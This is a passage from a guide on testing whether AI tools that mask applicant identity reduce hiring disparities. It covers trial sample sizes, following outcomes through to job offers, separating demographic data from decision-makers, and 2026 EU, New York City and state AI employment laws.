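| Conditions | Applications needed in total |
|---|---|
| As above | 4,900 |
| The disadvantaged group makes up 20% of applicants instead of half | 7,300 |
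| Recruiters see 30% of the "masked" applications unmasked | 10,000 |
| Masking narrows the gap by three points instead of six | 19,600 |

The third row reflects a common problem, which also affected the San Francisco pilot. The deployer should still compare cases by the arm the software assigned them to, since the cases people choose to skip may be unusual. Keeping skipped cases in their assigned arm dilutes the measured effect, so the trial needs more cases.

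The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which they are not if the same recruiter judges many of them. A recruiter who is strict with everyone has little effect on the comparison, because the strictness applies to both groups. Differences in how recruiters treat the two groups have a larger effect. Suppose the employer assigns ten recruiters to masked applications and ten to unmasked ones, and the gap between the groups varies across recruiters with a standard deviation of five points. With 4,900 applications, the chance of detecting the six-point change falls from 80% to about 49%.

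Having every recruiter read both kinds of application avoids most of this loss, but practice with masked files may change how recruiters read unmasked ones. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accepted that risk because only a few prosecutors made the initial charging decisions. An employer with hundreds of recruiters could reasonably assign each recruiter at random to read only one kind of application instead.

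A small employer can't run such a trial alone. With 100 applications in each cell, the smallest change it could reliably detect is 21 points. It could run the trial with other employers that use the same system, as long as the analysis keeps their jobs separate. Or it could rely on the earlier tests and be open about what those tests leave unknown.

### Following both arms to the offer

A trial that measures only who gets an interview can make masking look successful even when it hasn't changed anyone's chance of getting a job. This can happen if recruiters learn applicants' identities when the interviews begin.

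| | Men, unmasked | Women, unmasked | Men, masked | Women, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Interviewed | 200 | 140 | 170 | 170 |
| Offers | 50 | 35 | 51 | 34 |
| Offers per interview | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |

Masking eliminates the interview gap, yet women receive one fewer offer than before. The deployer can find the stage where women fall behind by dividing women's success rate by men's at each stage. The product of these ratios is the ratio for the whole process.

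| | Interview stage | Offer stage | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Masked | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The disparity has moved from the first stage to the second, but this does not prove that the interviewers discriminated. Masking let 30 more women reach the interview, and if they were the weakest of the 170, a lower success rate would be fair. To find out, the employer can ask everyone the same questions and have a second evaluator score written answers without knowing who gave them. If women's answers are as good as men's but women get fewer offers, the interview is causing the disparity.

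Offers are rare, so a gap in offer rates is hard to measure. If masking changed the two groups' offer rates from 5% and 3.5% to 4.25% each, the formula shows that detecting the change would take about 5,670 applicants per cell, or 22,700 in all. A trial of 4,900 will usually leave the effect on offers uncertain, so the deployer should report the margin of error instead of claiming that there was no effect.

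The same applies to the quality of the people hired. A trial of 4,900 applicants would produce about 104 offers in each arm. Even if everyone accepted, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference in performance, of at least about 0.4 standard deviations. Managers' ratings may also carry the bias the mask was meant to remove, so the employer should add less subjective measures, such as error rates or whether hires stay a year.

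The count has to begin with everyone who applied, including people who abandon an AI interview.

### Holding identity data away from the judge

All of these comparisons require knowing each applicant's group, which the system hides. A deployer that permanently deletes this information can't find out whether its mask works. A deployer can avoid this problem by storing the information where the people and software making decisions can't access it.

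1. Applicants answer questions about sex, ethnicity, age and disability on a separate, voluntary form, which explains that recruiters will not see the answers.
2. Software stores the answers under a random code. Someone outside recruitment holds the file that links codes to application numbers.
3. The masking tool, the recruiters and any model that scores applicants have no access to either file.
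4. An analyst receives the codes, groups, trial arms and outcomes, without names. Only the leakage and meaning tests also need the text of applications.
5. The analyst reports rates for groups, and leaves out any group so small that a reader could identify someone in it.
6. The employer deletes the linking file on a fixed date, after the follow-up and any period for which the law requires it to keep records.

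In the EU, ethnicity, religion and health are special categories of personal data, so the employer also needs a specific legal ground for collecting them.

Voluntary demographic forms leave some applicants' gender unknown. If 40% of applicants answer, and the selection rate among them is six points higher for men than for women, there could still be no gap overall if women were four points ahead among the other 60%. The employer can check how plausible this is by comparing the overall selection rates of people who answered and people who didn't.

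US employers may soon have one less reason to keep such data. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, voted 2–1 to end the annual reports on sex and race that larger companies have filed since 1966. The change still needs final approval after a period of public comment. These reports count employees rather than applicants, so they cannot be used to test a masking system. But an employer that also stopped collecting its own demographic data would lose the means to test one.

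### What the law requires as of December 2026

The EU AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. An amendment moved the date the rules for these systems apply from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight are unchanged.

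The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 the EU had published only one, on quality management, so employers still lack an official standard for testing bias. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the delay mainly gave the EU more time. A duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2026, and it covers AI interviewers. The act exempts some systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exemption might cover a tool that only deletes names, but probably not one that ranks applicants.

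New York City's Local Law 144 allows an employer to use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the US. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

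The law covers tools whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces a human decision. That includes a mediator that scores applicants, but probably not one that only redacts. Compliance has been patchy because employers largely judge for themselves whether the law applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's example calculation appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers, so a tool could pass despite disparities like those they found at pymetrics. An employer should ask its auditor for results by job, even though the guidance doesn't require them. The city agency that enforces the law has become more aggressive in general, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

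State rules vary, and several are about to change.

- **Illinois.** A law on AI in employment has been in effect since January 1, 2026, according to the AI Law Tracker. It forbids employers to use AI in a way that results in discrimination, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, and requires them to tell people when they use AI in such decisions. A mask that hides names but passes zip codes to a scoring model could therefore create a legal problem.
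- **California.** Civil rights regulations in force since October 2025 make employers keep data from automated decision systems for four years, and allow evidence of bias testing, or of its absence, to count in discrimination cases. Separate privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027, but only for businesses that the state's privacy law covers, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains.
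- **Colorado.** The state repealed its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 and replaced it with a narrower law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Draft rules from October include a duty of meaningful human review. In Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that the state has promised only informally to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended because of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. Deployers should still prepare for the January date, since a suspension can end at short notice.

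In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines, the source of the 0.8 threshold, are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them. The Justice Department's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and state and city laws remain in force.

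An employer can still calculate the ratios to check whether its mask works. It should use them to correct the process for everyone, because changing one applicant's result based on race or sex would risk a claim of disparate treatment.

### When to keep, change or withdraw the system

Before the trial, the deployer should write down which results would lead to which decision. Otherwise the people who bought the system can choose whichever measure makes it look best afterwards.

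| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The interview gap narrows, the offer gap narrows or holds steady, and new hires do as well as before | Keep the mask |
| Masked applications leak far more than the baseline, and the gap persists | Mask more cues, then repeat the leakage and meaning tests |
| The mask removes more relevant facts for one group | Stop using it until this is fixed |
| The interview gap closes but the offer gap doesn't | Keep the mask and change the interview |
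| One group drops out more often under the system | Change the step at which they leave, or withdraw it |
| A large enough test finds no gap without masking | Don't introduce a costly mask to fix one |
| The disadvantaged group receives fewer offers with masking | Withdraw the mask |

A gap can also narrow because the better-off group loses interviews and nobody gains any, as may have happened in Canada. This suggests that recruiters are interviewing fewer applicants, because if the number of interviews were fixed, the lost places should go to other people. The employer should then find out what information recruiters are missing before it keeps the mask.

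Many trials will end without a clear answer. With 1,225 cases per cell, the margin of error on the change in the gap is about 4.2 points. If the gap appears to narrow by three points, the true effect could be from a narrowing of about seven points to a widening of about one. Because that result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, the employer should extend the trial.

Because masking could do harm, someone outside the project should check the figures when half the cases are in. If the gap has widened by nine points by then, about three times the standard error, chance is a poor explanation and the employer should stop the trial.

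These decisions can differ between jobs. An employer might keep the mask for office posts, where it narrowed the gap, and withdraw it for management posts, where recruiters had been fairly taking career breaks into account. A new model, a different redaction list or a new group of recruiters can change the result, so the employer should repeat the leakage, meaning and swap tests after each change. The employer should also keep a small random share of applications unmasked for comparison.
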